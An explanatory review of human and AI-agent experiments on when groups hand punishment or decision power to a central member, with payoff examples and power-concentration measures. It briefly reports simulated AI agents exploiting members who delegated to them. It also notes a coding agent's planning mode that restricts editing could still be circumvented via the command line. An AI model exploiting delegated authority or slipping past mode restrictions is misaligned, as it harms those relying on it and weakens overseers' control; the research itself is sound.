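# Which Environmental Conditions Push Interacting AI Agents Toward Centralized Control

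## The question and the games used to study it

Groups that share a resource, or jointly fund something they all use, need a way to deal with members who take too much or pay too little. Members can fine one another, or they can leave this to a few of them. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, give the example of Wikipedia, where anyone can write but only a small share of editors may enforce policy and sanction others.

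A group's institution is its set of rules for who may decide, monitor and punish. Control is centralized when one or a few members can make binding decisions for the others or penalize them. Often someone outside the group sets this up, as when a company appoints a manager. Centralization is harder to explain when the members start as equals and nobody assigns a ruler. Which environmental conditions lead such a group to give one member control over the rest? Candidates include how accurately members see each other's behavior, how much a member gives up to punish another, how fast a resource regrows and how easily a member can leave. These conditions are environmental because an experimenter can set them without changing the members.

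Economists and psychologists have studied the question for decades in laboratory experiments with people. Computer scientists now put AI agents in the same situations, mostly in two games.

### The public goods game

In the linear public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. All players choose at the same time. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed number and shares it equally among the players, whatever each of them gave. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player *i* as

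payoff of *i* = (*e* − *c*ᵢ) + *α* × (sum of all contributions) / *N*

where *e* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *c*ᵢ is what player *i* gives, *α* is the multiplier and *N* is the number of players.

If five players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, one token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens for the group. The giver gets back a fifth of that, 0.32 tokens, and so loses 0.68 tokens by giving. This holds no matter what the other four do, so a player who cares only about their own tokens gives nothing, even though the group gains 0.6 tokens for each token given.

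| What the players do | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 20 | 32 | – | 160 |
| Four give 20, one gives nothing | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
| One gives 20, four give nothing | 6.4 | 26.4 | 112 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 100 |

If one player gives nothing while the other four give everything, that player keeps 20 tokens and still collects a fifth of the multiplied pool (80 × 1.6 / 5 = 25.6). Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding. The free rider ends up with 13.6 tokens more than under full cooperation, and each of the other four ends up with 6.4 fewer. The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, because a lower multiplier makes giving reduce the group's total, and a higher one makes giving profitable for the giver.

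At first, people give more than the selfish calculation predicts. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which players began by giving 40 to 60 percent of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter attribute this decline to the many people who will cooperate as long as others do, but hate to be the "sucker" who pays for free riders. A few selfish players are then enough to bring down everyone else's contributions.

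### The common-pool resource game

Here players are tempted to take too much, and what they leave affects the next round. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes a typical laboratory version. Participants play commercial fishers and choose a catch in each of ten seasons. They may learn that the fish will reproduce more slowly if the stock falls too low.

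The best-known version for AI agents is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, the program carries out the catches simultaneously and makes them public, and the agents then talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

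The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, 10 each, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the first month leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 remain, so their total catch is 160 tons. At 10 tons each per month, they would have caught 600 over the year.

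Agents are tempted to overfish because they share the resulting loss. An agent that takes one ton above the sustainable level gets that ton immediately, while all five agents share the loss of two tons from the lake a month later. Unlike in the public goods game, however, even a purely selfish agent has some reason to hold back, because fish left in the water breed and one month of overfishing can do damage that later restraint cannot repair.

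### Five answers to free riding

In peer punishment, the simplest of these, each member may pay to reduce another member's payoff. Fehr and Gächter ran the classic test with 112 students in Zurich. Groups of four played with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member, a multiplier of 1.6 again. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member had given and could then assign punishment points. Each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points against the same person cost 30.

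Allowing players to buy punishment points raised contributions sharply, although standard theory predicted no effect because selfish players would never buy them. In groups with fixed membership, average giving in the final round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it, according to the longer working-paper version (Fehr and Gächter 1999). In other groups, the experimenters reshuffled members every round, so a punisher had little chance of benefiting from the target's better behavior later. The final-round average in those groups was 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. The threat alone accounted for part of the increase, because contributions jumped in the round when the option was introduced, before anyone had used it.

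Under central punishment, only one authority may punish. That authority can be a member or an automatic rule. The difference matters here because an automatic rule gives no member power over the others. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016), the authority was a member, a leader who could spend tokens to fine any of five followers. Each token the leader spent took two tokens from the follower.

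Pool punishment works like a police force that members pay for in advance. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, had players decide whether to pay a tax of €0.50 before they knew whether anyone would free ride. Each free rider then lost €1 for every player who had paid. The tax was the same whether there were four free riders or none. Peer punishers in the same experiment paid €0.50 for each person they punished, so they paid nothing when everybody cooperated.

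A group can have a leader without punishment by letting one member decide how much everyone gives or harvests. In experiments by John Hamman and colleagues, groups voluntarily let an elected member set their contributions and could later replace one who served them badly.

With voting, the members decide on the rules together. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five AI agents in the GovSim fishery propose rules and vote on them, and the program puts the winning rules into effect. A vote can spread control or concentrate it. For example, a majority may cap everyone's catch or elect a leader with the sole right to punish. Real institutions mix these forms, and in some experiments the groups choose among them.

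### Why peer punishment can fail

Members would have little reason to hand power to anyone if they could always police one another at little loss to themselves, but peer punishment has two weaknesses that give them a reason to do so.

The first is that punishing is a contribution to the common good, and members can leave it to others. In the five-player game, if each token spent on punishment removes three from its target, somebody has to spend five tokens to wipe out the free rider's 13.6-token gain. If the free rider then starts to give, each of the four contributors earns 6.4 tokens more per round. After one such round, the punisher is 1.4 tokens ahead and the other three contributors are 6.4 ahead, so each contributor would rather someone else did the punishing. Members who contribute but leave punishment to others are called second-order free riders, and if all the contributors do this,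 the original free rider goes unpunished.

Pool punishment has the same problem, because members can also decline to pay the tax. When Traulsen and colleagues offered only pool punishment and fined only those who gave nothing to the common good, few players paid for the police. When they also fined contributors who had not paid the tax, use of the police rose sharply and free riding fell. Average earnings also fell by about a third, because the tax was due even when there was nobody to fine.

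The other weakness is antisocial punishment, which is aimed at members who contributed. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. They counted punishment as antisocial when the target had given at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in some cities, but in others players punished generous members as harshly as free riders, and the option to punish did not raise cooperation. With punishment available, average giving ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. Revenge is part of the explanation, since across all the cities combined, players who had received more punishment in one round dealt out more antisocial punishment in the next.

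The Zurich result does not hold everywhere, and some researchers doubt the usual interpretation even where it does. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review field studies in which people seldom punish when they can, and laboratory studies in which punished players increase their cooperation no more than they would have anyway in response to cooperative partners. They suspect that many punishers want to catch up with or get ahead of their targets rather than reform them.

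Central punishment reduces at least one of these problems. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) compared the two systems and found that cooperators were often punished when every member could punish, but less often when only one could. However, cooperation was no higher with a single punisher. A single punisher also has their own interests. In the main condition of Ozono and colleagues' experiment, followers funded the leader, who kept any unspent money. Five of the 27 leaders punished only followers who withheld this funding, and spared those who paid the leader but gave nothing to the group.

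### AI agents as players

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the actions. To place one in a game, the experimenter writes a text prompt that gives the rules and the recent history and asks for a decision. The model replies with, for example, a number of tokens. A program then reads the number, computes everyone's payoffs, adds them to the history and sends the next prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran seven agents this way for 15 rounds. Each prompt contained the rules, the agent's own last five rounds and anonymous data about the others, but no hint about what the agent should aim for. The agents could not talk to each other.

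GovSim adds conversation, and its first results were poor. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two similar settings, a pasture and a river. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the environment. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs it with groups of three and five.

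Findings about people do not automatically apply to AI agents. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that eight of eleven models matched people's giving in the first round of a public goods game, but none matched it at the end. Models also differ from people in how they use punishment. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, people had punished more than they rewarded, while all nine model variants rewarded more than they punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. If peer punishment does little among AI agents, the human argument for replacing it with a central authority may apply to them more strongly. It may also not apply at all, since agents that seldom punish or retaliate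 never have the feuds that make people want a central authority.

The original GovSim could not settle this question because it gave all agents the same role and rights. Newer designs give some agents power over others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the experimenter appoints a ruler by giving one agent the formal right to seize whatever remains in the shared pool. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, instead let authority arise from the agents' own choices. They study this because people and organizations increasingly let AI agents decide on their behalf, and nobody knows whether the checks that limit leaders in human groups also work among such agents.

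Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated 30 agents, each choosing whether to stay independent or hand its decisions to another agent, called a center. A center and the agents who have delegated to it form a constituency. Joining saves money because members split a fixed cost, but the center can exploit them for private gain, and they can leave if they notice. Over ten runs, no permanent ruler emerged. The agents repeatedly formed polycentric arrangements, with several centers competing for members. These arrangements kept changing as large constituencies grew, lost the members their centers exploited, and formed again. When placed in identical situations, the models GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol were about equally willing to become centers, but Sol began to exploit its members more often. Because the choice of model affects how agents use power, an experimenter who changes the model and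 the environment at once cannot separate their effects.

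## Defining and measuring centralized control

Centralized control is the power of one or a few agents to bind or penalize the others. A decision is binding if it takes effect whether or not the affected agents agree. Peer punishment does not centralize control, because every member has the same power to penalize. Control becomes more centralized as fewer agents hold the power to decide or penalize.

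An experimenter should determine who has such power from the rules in the program that runs the game, because titles and roles can mislead. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists the outcomes that matter and identifies the smallest groups of participants that can bring each one about. In the GovSim fishery, one outcome could be that agent C catches at most 8 tons this month. If agent A can impose that limit alone, A has control over C. If the limit takes effect only when three of the five agents vote for it, no single agent has control.

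Chen and colleagues applied the method to AI coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading a password. In OpenAI's Codex, switching from a mode that asks the user for approval to Full Access mode barely changed what the system could do (597 outcomes against 599), but the share of those outcomes that the AI assistant could bring about alone rose from 53 to 100 percent. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts file editing. In that mode, the assistant could still bring about all 537 outcomes available in the normal mode because it could edit files through the command line.

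### What resembles centralized control

An agent that everyone consults has influence, but the others can stop listening. The same is true of a coordinator that proposes a catch for each agent but lets the agents decide. If they always follow the proposals, the catch data will be the same as if the coordinator had set the catches itself. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases only by checking what the program does when an agent ignores a proposal.

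Wealth is also separate from control. An agent with 80 of the group's 100 tokens cannot fine anyone unless the rules allow it. Where members pay to punish others, a rich agent can punish more, so wealth can give it power. But in the experiment by Gross and colleagues described below, powerful members earned less than the others.

A hierarchy that a designer fixes in advance gives one agent control, but it is not evidence that the environment produced that control. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), the experimenter sets a number between 0 and 1. At 0, a central controller plans, assigns and reviews the work, and at 1 the agents coordinate among themselves. This design can be used to compare how well the arrangements perform, but not to find out which one the agents would have chosen.

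### Networks that concentrate influence or work

Two 2026 studies of language-model agents found that some agents ended up with more connections or work than others, although no designer had named them leaders. Both studies explain this by preferential attachment, in which agents that already have many connections attract more.

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew networks of agents that answered questions together or debated. Each network started with four unconnected agents, two from each of two types that differed in model or assigned role. In each of 100 steps, the program paired up agents, and one agent in each pair wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate. The other could refuse, or grant it some amount of text, extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort. A new agent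 joined in about half of the steps, which gives roughly 54 agents by the end, although the abstract's figure is 100.

The study measures an agent type's influence as the communication it sends divided by the communication it receives. Stronger models, such as GPT-4.1, usually had more influence than weaker ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini. But an agent's role could matter more than its model's ability. When all agents ran on the same Gemini model, those told to explain gained more influence than those told to verify, and they generally kept this lead even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. False claims also spread further when they started with well-connected agents.

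None of this is control, because the receiving agent could turn down any proposal and no agent could command or fine another. The program itself also favored whichever type was already ahead. The probability that it picked a type as the target of a proposal was

(communication received by the type + 1.5 × number of agents of the type) / (the same sum for all agents)

After 100 steps, the network has 300 units of communication. If a type makes up 27 of the 54 agents and has received 180 of them, the program picks that type 58 percent of the time, before any agent makes a decision. The prompts also named the model behind each agent, so the preference for stronger models may partly be a preference for their names.

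Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, measured how work was divided among agents. In about 98,000 runs, groups of 8 to 512 agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, worked on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. The agents could assign subtasks, revise or contradict one another's claims, and merge several claims into one. The most active tenth of agents did 21 percent of the work in groups of 32 and 29 percent in groups of 512.

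"Elite" is a strong word for this, because at 512 agents the work was about as concentrated as if 328 of them had shared it equally. The reinforcement behind this concentration was also weak. The study models the chance that agents build on a claim as proportional to *x* to the power *β*, where *x* is the activity the claim has already attracted. The estimate of *β* for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, so agents were only about 1.4 times as likely to build on a claim with ten times as much activity.

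Hubs built into the communication layout do not explain all of the concentration. The most active tenth of agents did 32 percent of the work both in the star layout, where one agent sits in the middle, and when every agent could reach every other. In a chain, they did 17 percent.

The study cannot show who was in charge, because it measures contributions, and an overworked subordinate can contribute as much as a boss. To study control, an experimenter would have to add a power that some agents can hold over others, then measure which agents end up holding it.

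### Measuring how power is divided

Let *p*ᵢ be the power of agent *i*, for example the number of tokens it can take from another agent for each token it spends. Its share *s*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ divided by the total power in the group. Suppose five agents, A to E, each start with a power of 1, and D and E then give theirs to A. The powers go from 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 to 3, 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
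|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | highest *s*ᵢ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Herfindahl index | sum of all *s*ᵢ² | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Gini coefficient | sum of the differences in power between all pairs of agents / (number of agents × total power) | 0 | 0.56 |
| A's voting power (Banzhaf index), simple majority | A's decisive votes / all agents' decisive votes | 0.20 | 1 |

The largest share is the easiest measure to interpret, but it does not reflect how the other agents divide the rest. Powers of 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 would also give a largest share of 0.60. The Herfindahl index differs between the two cases, at 0.44 for the original example and 0.52 for this one. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally powerful agents that would produce the same concentration. This effective number falls from 5 to about 2.3 in the original example.

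The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole group. It is 0 when all agents have equal power, and its maximum rises with group size, from 0.80 for five agents to 0.97 for 30. To compare groups of different sizes, an experimenter can divide the coefficient by its maximum, so 0.56 in a group of five becomes 0.70. The Herfindahl index also depends on group size. Under complete equality, it is 0.20 for five agents and 0.03 for 30.

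These three measures suit powers that agents use separately, such as fines. When the powers are votes, shares can mislead. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which each agent is decisive, meaning that the coalition wins with that agent and loses without it, and divides that count by the total for all agents. With 3 of the 5 votes, A wins every simple majority alone and the other four agents are never decisive, so A's index is 1 although its share of the votes is only 0.60. If a decision needs four votes instead, A must find an ally in B or C. A is then decisive in 12 coalitions and B and C in 4 each, which gives indices of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A group can therefore end a leader's absolute power by changing the voting rule, even if every agent keeps the same number of votes.

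An agent may also hold several kinds of power at once. To measure this, Chen and colleagues give each participant a score for each outcome, equal to 1 divided by the size of the smallest group in which that participant is needed to bring the outcome about, and then average the scores. Suppose an agent can fine others alone, can expel them only together with one other agent, and has no part in changing the rules. Its scores are 1, 1/2 and 0, which average 0.5.

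The experimenter should also record who can revoke a grant of power, how many agents must act together to do so and how long it takes, because these numbers don't measure whether the others can take the power back. If D can withdraw its grant before the next round, D alone can change the powers to 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, and A loses its majority. If withdrawal needs a majority of the current votes, A can block it indefinitely. Whether the agents ever revoke a grant is a separate question, since some groups keep a leader they are free to replace.

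The agents who punish can also differ from those who have the right to punish. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that group members tacitly left punishment to the strongest among them, even when the strongest lost money by punishing. No one had transferred any rights, so a log of punishments would show a center even though the right to punish was not centralized. An experimenter needs to record both who punishes and who is allowed to, but only the record of rights measures centralized control as defined here.

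### An experiment with transferable power

Gross and colleagues gave people a direct way to concentrate power. They put 350 Maastricht University students in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pooled contributions by 1.5. After seeing the contributions, students could buy punishment points for one token each. Each point took from its target a number of tokens equal to the punisher's power.

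Everyone started with a power of 1. From the third round on, students in 27 of the groups could give any part of their power to other members free of charge, in steps of 0.1, and the recipients could not refuse it. A student who received all of one other member's power could remove two tokens per point, while the giver's points no longer had any effect. Transfers carried over to the next round unless the giver changed them.

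In 16 other groups, everyone kept a power of 1 throughout. The remaining 27 groups were matched to the groups with free transfers. Each student in a matched group always had the same power as a counterpart in the original group. Power was therefore exactly as concentrated in the matched groups, but their members had no say in who held it.

In all three conditions, students began by giving about half their tokens. In the regression estimates, contributions then fell by 0.28 tokens per round with fixed power and rose by about 0.18 with free transfers. In the twin groups they fell by about 0.06 per round, which was not significantly different from the trend with fixed power. Earnings grew significantly faster with free transfers than in the twin groups, so concentrated power alone was not enough to match the earnings growth with free transfers. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect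 of having a choice from the effect of choosing well, because the copied power went to students whether or not they were willing to punish.

Over the experiment, students gave more power to members who had contributed at least the group average in the first round than to those who had contributed less. They also gave more to members who had punished free riders in the second round than to those who had not. Those who gave power away had mostly punished less than average. Delegation thus turned second-order free riders into supporters of a punisher, and the others did not penalize them for it. Students who gained power punished free riders more often, but earned less than the rest of their group because they paid for the punishment themselves.

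Power became concentrated gradually, and far from completely. At the first opportunity, 37 percent of the students transferred some power. After that, the power of the strongest member grew by an average of 0.02 per round, or about a third of one student's starting power by the end. When power became more concentrated, members raised their contributions in the same round, before anyone had used that power.

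Contributions rose over time in 17 of the 27 groups (the successful groups) and fell in the other 10. Both sets of groups started with similar contributions, and for the first third of the experiment they were also alike in how concentrated power was and in who held it. Later, the successful groups concentrated more power in one member, more often the one who had been most willing to punish free riders. Members of the other groups gave away no less power, at least during the first two thirds of the experiment, but they moved it away from the strongest member or passed it around in circles.

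This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between conditions, because the researchers sorted the groups by how they turned out. Choosing a good punisher may have raised contributions, but members may also have left power where it was because contributions were rising.

### Wanting a center and having one

The unsuccessful groups show why an experimenter should measure the demand for a center separately from the resulting distribution of power. One measure of demand is the fraction of all power that members give away. In the five-agent example, D and E give away 2 of the 5 units, so demand is 0.4 and the largest share rises to 0.6. If instead A gives everything to B, B to C, C to D, D to E and E to A, demand reaches its maximum of 1. Yet everyone still has a power of 1, because each agent wanted a different one to be in charge.

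Voting can make demand for centralized control and the distribution of power differ even more sharply. Suppose a majority of five agents can appoint a single punisher. If three vote to do so, the appointed agent has all the power. If only two do, power stays equally divided. A condition that changes one agent's vote can therefore raise demand from 0.4 to 0.6 and the largest share of power from 0.2 to 1. Someone who measured only the distribution would see a huge effect in this case, but no effect if a condition raised the number of votes from zero to two.

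The twin groups had the opposite case, a center without demand, which also arises whenever the designer appoints the ruler. A study of how the environment affects agents' choices should therefore report the votes or transfers first, then the distribution that the group's rules produced from them.

### One model in every seat

All the measures so far count agents, which can hide a center when the agents are copies of one model. Five agents with equal power have a Herfindahl index of 0.20, but if all five run on the same model, the index calculated by model is 1. Copies can still act differently because each has its own role, history and random variation. But they share the same training and probably its flaws, and whoever changes the model changes all five at once. The same applies to rival centers like those Mukhopadhyay and colleagues observed, if one model runs all of them.

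Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding agents that look the same in a simple count. In replication, an added agent receives the same authority as an existing one, so either can act alone. This happened in Codex, where assistants started by the main assistant had the same authority score as the main assistant, 0.764 in the mode that asks for approval. In separation, the added agent's consent becomes necessary, so two must act together, and only this arrangement limits what a single agent can do.

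Separation does not guarantee an independent check. In one Codex mode, a human user must approve certain actions, and in another, an AI reviewer approves them. Both modes get the same separation score, with 279 of the 597 possible outcomes requiring two participants. The score counts participants and does not measure how similarly they judge. If the reviewer were a copy of the assistant, it could make the same mistake and approve the action.

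An experimenter should calculate the concentration of power both by agent and by model. If every agent runs the same model, concentration by model is always 1, whatever the environmental conditions. An experiment with such a group can still show whether a condition leads the agents to hand power to one agent. But if power stays evenly spread, that does not establish that the agents decide independently.

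## Choosing how the agents select an institution

Suppose three of five agents want a single agent to do all the punishing, and the other two do not. Whether the group gets a central punisher depends on how the experimenter lets the agents choose.

| Selection procedure | Result | What the result alone does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent moves to the group it prefers | Three agents live under a punisher, two without one | Whether the three also wanted power over the two who stayed away |
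| Majority ballot | All five live under a punisher | That two agents voted against it |
| Unanimous agreement to join | Nobody lives under a punisher | That three agents wanted one |
| Election of an agent who decides for all | All five live under a leader | Whether anyone wanted a leader |

Recording every move and vote recovers much of this information, but not all, because agents may choose differently under different procedures. An agent might vote for a punisher who can fine everybody, yet see no point in joining one whom free riders can avoid. Gross and colleagues also let members transfer punishment power, and other experimenters have let them write laws and vote on them, or volunteer to become a center.

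### Moving between groups

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) ran the best-known experiment with free movement, using 84 people in seven groups of 12. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European labs (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023).

In each of 30 rounds, players first joined an institution with sanctions or one without. They then played a public goods game within that institution, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Afterwards everyone received 20 more tokens, which members of the sanctioning institution could spend on punishment or rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on rewards gave the target one. At the end of the round, all 12 players saw what everyone in both institutions had given and earned.

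| Original experiment | With sanctions, round 1 | Without, round 1 | With sanctions, round 30 | Without, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, punishment made the sanctioning institution less profitable, and most people avoided it. By the end, nearly everyone had joined.

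Five of the seven labs met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 percent of the players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw those who did so did not earn significantly more than the others. More than half of the players in every lab chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance to choose them in the original study did not recur.

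These people were willing to live under enforcement, but every member of the sanctioning institution could punish, so the experiment did not test whether they would accept a single enforcer.

Free movement can also make an institution seem more effective than it is. In the original experiment, members of the sanctioning institution contributed more than members of the other institution from the first round, before anyone had been punished. The threat of punishment may explain this, but people who were already more cooperative may also have been more likely to join. In that case, the gap in contributions partly reflects who joined each institution.

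Moving also changes the incentives, because a member who contributes a token gets back 1.6 tokens divided by the number of members. In an institution with 12 members, the contributor loses 0.87 tokens. If two players split off, each loses only 0.20 per token contributed, so they may cooperate more just because their group is small. The experimenter could instead fix the return to each member, say at 0.4 tokens. The contributor then always loses 0.6, but the group gains more from each token as it grows, which gives agents a reason to join the larger institution. Either way, the experimenter should report the size of each institution in every round.

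### Joining by unanimous agreement

Here, players decide whether to bind themselves to an institution. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studies a game in which players first say whether they are willing to join one. Those who are willing then decide whether to put it into effect, which requires all of them to agree. If they do, an automatic penalty makes the members contribute everything, while outsiders remain free to give nothing.

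Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and each token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Without an institution, nobody contributes and everyone earns 20. If all four join the institution and contribute all their tokens, each earns 32. If only three join, they earn 24 each and the outsider earns 44. Three selfish players would accept this because 24 is more than the 20 they would earn without an institution, but two would not, because they would earn only 16 each.

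The theoretical analysis by Kosfeld and colleagues allows for institutions that cover only some of the players. In the experiment, people formed institutions, which raised cooperation and earnings, though not every group succeeded. People often refused to commit themselves if someone else could free-ride, so the institutions that formed tended to include everyone. A player who votes no may therefore want the institution but object to someone else free-riding, and an experimenter who counts only the institutions that form will underestimate the demand for them.

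A weaker requirement does not necessarily solve this problem. Gerber and coauthors compared a rule that required everyone to take part with rules that allowed partial participation, and found that the weaker rules did not produce more institutions. *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* compares voting rules that members use to decide how much each must give. When the option with the most votes won, players started far fewer institutions than under unanimity, but put a larger share of those they started into effect. These effects offset each other, so contributions were about the same. Players may have started more institutions under unanimity because joining is less risky when they can veto the result.

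Unanimous joining also works poorly in large groups. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) found that institutions almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve people instead of four. An experimenter who used this procedure with 30 agents might see no institutions under any environmental condition and wrongly conclude that the conditions make no difference.

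Because the penalty is automatic, this procedure can show whether agents accept binding rules, but not whether they accept a central authority. To test that, the experimenter has to put one of the agents in charge of the penalties.

### Electing a member who decides for everyone

In the first experiment in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (Hamman, Weber and Woon, 2011), groups contributed in full when an elected leader decided what everyone gave. This was mainly because they elected members who cared about the group and replaced leaders who did not make everyone contribute in full.

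Some leaders instead exempted a bare majority and made the others contribute. In a group of five with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, everyone earns 32 tokens if all give everything. If the leader and two allies keep their tokens while the other two must give all of theirs, the three earn 32.8 each, a gain of 0.8, and the two earn 12.8 each, a loss of 19.2.

Whether such an alliance is profitable depends on the multiplier. A majority of *k* members in a group of *N* gains by exempting itself only if the multiplier is below *N*/*k*, which is 1.67 for three members out of five. At a multiplier of 2, the three allies would each earn 36 by exempting themselves but 40 if everyone gave. An experimenter can therefore change whether this exploitation is profitable without changing the election rules. A leader who exempts only themselves always gains in that round but may lose the next election.

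Hamman and colleagues imposed an election on people in the first experiment, so it measures whom people choose and how they hold that person to account, but not whether they wanted a leader. In the second experiment, delegation required the group's agreement, and groups gave up their authority only when they could talk beforehand. An experimenter who finds no demand for a leader among agents that cannot talk to each other should therefore repeat the test with conversation allowed before concluding that the agents do not want one.

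### How the menu changes the choice

The other institutions on offer can also affect how many agents choose a center. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let 128 people in 11 groups move freely among four institutions for 20 rounds:

- no punishment
- peer punishment
- peer punishment with a norm request, in which each member privately stated how much everyone should give and then saw the average answer
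- central punishment with the same norm request, in which members elected one of themselves each round to do all the punishing

Members did not have to follow the average request. In all three institutions with punishment, each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Peer punishers paid these tokens themselves, but under central punishment all members shared the cost equally.

In the first round, 37 percent chose no punishment, 36 percent chose peer punishment with the norm request, and 26 percent chose central punishment. Almost nobody chose peer punishment without the request, the form that most earlier experiments had used. Once choices settled, about 55 percent were under central punishment and 45 percent under peer punishment with the request.

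In a further version of the experiment, Fehr and Williams removed the norm request from both forms of punishment. In the last five rounds, about 70 percent of people then chose central punishment and about 30 percent chose peer punishment. Removing the request lowered cooperation and earnings under peer punishment over the first 12 rounds, but under elected punishers for at most the first three. People thus became more willing to accept central punishment when the alternative worked less well, even though central punishment itself had not improved.

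The size of this shift is uncertain, because members of the same group tended to settle in the same institution. *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation* (2017), the earlier version of the paper, reports that everyone ended up under central punishment in four of the 11 groups, as did most people in a fifth group. In the other six, at least two thirds chose peer punishment. Two groups switching could therefore move the average by up to 18 percentage points, more than the 15-point shift itself. The first-round choices are stronger evidence, since people made them before they could follow one another. Removing the norm request lowered the share choosing peer punishment by about 20 points from the start, although at first the gain went to the institution without punishment.

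The rules for the central punisher matter too. Fehr and Williams contrast their result with an experiment by Andreas Nicklisch and colleagues, which gave one member a permanent right to punish without an election. Many of these authorities punished members who had given more than average, and when everyone could see contributions accurately, central punishment was less popular than peer punishment. If an experimenter offers agents "a central punisher" without saying how someone gets and loses the job, the agents have to guess what they are choosing.

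Cost sharing creates another ambiguity. Someone who preferred the elected punisher to peer punishment may have wanted a single authority, or may only have wanted the others to help pay. An experimenter could tell these motives apart by adding peer punishment with shared costs or by making the central punisher pay alone.

### Why a chosen rule can work better than an imposed one

Groups often cooperate more under a rule they have chosen than under the same rule imposed on them. One reason is that more cooperative people tend to choose different institutions from less cooperative people. Fehr and Williams let 128 people choose their institutions and assigned another 128 to the same sequence of institutions. In both institutions with norm requests, the people who could choose cooperated more at first, and the difference disappeared only after round 12. Among those who could choose, the people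 who had given the most in five practice rounds without punishment were more likely to choose an institution with punishment in the first round.

People who chose their institution also elected better punishers. In the first round, they elected the member who had given the most in the practice rounds 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent among people who had no such choice. Over all the rounds, elected punishers rarely punished anyone who had given more than average, whether or not members had chosen the institution.

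Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) designed an experiment to rule out sorting. Players voted on whether to adopt a rule that changed the payoffs of a social dilemma to encourage cooperation. A computer then randomly either applied the result of the vote or set the rule itself. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way, some of whom got the rule by vote and others from the computer. The rule increased cooperation more when it came from a vote.

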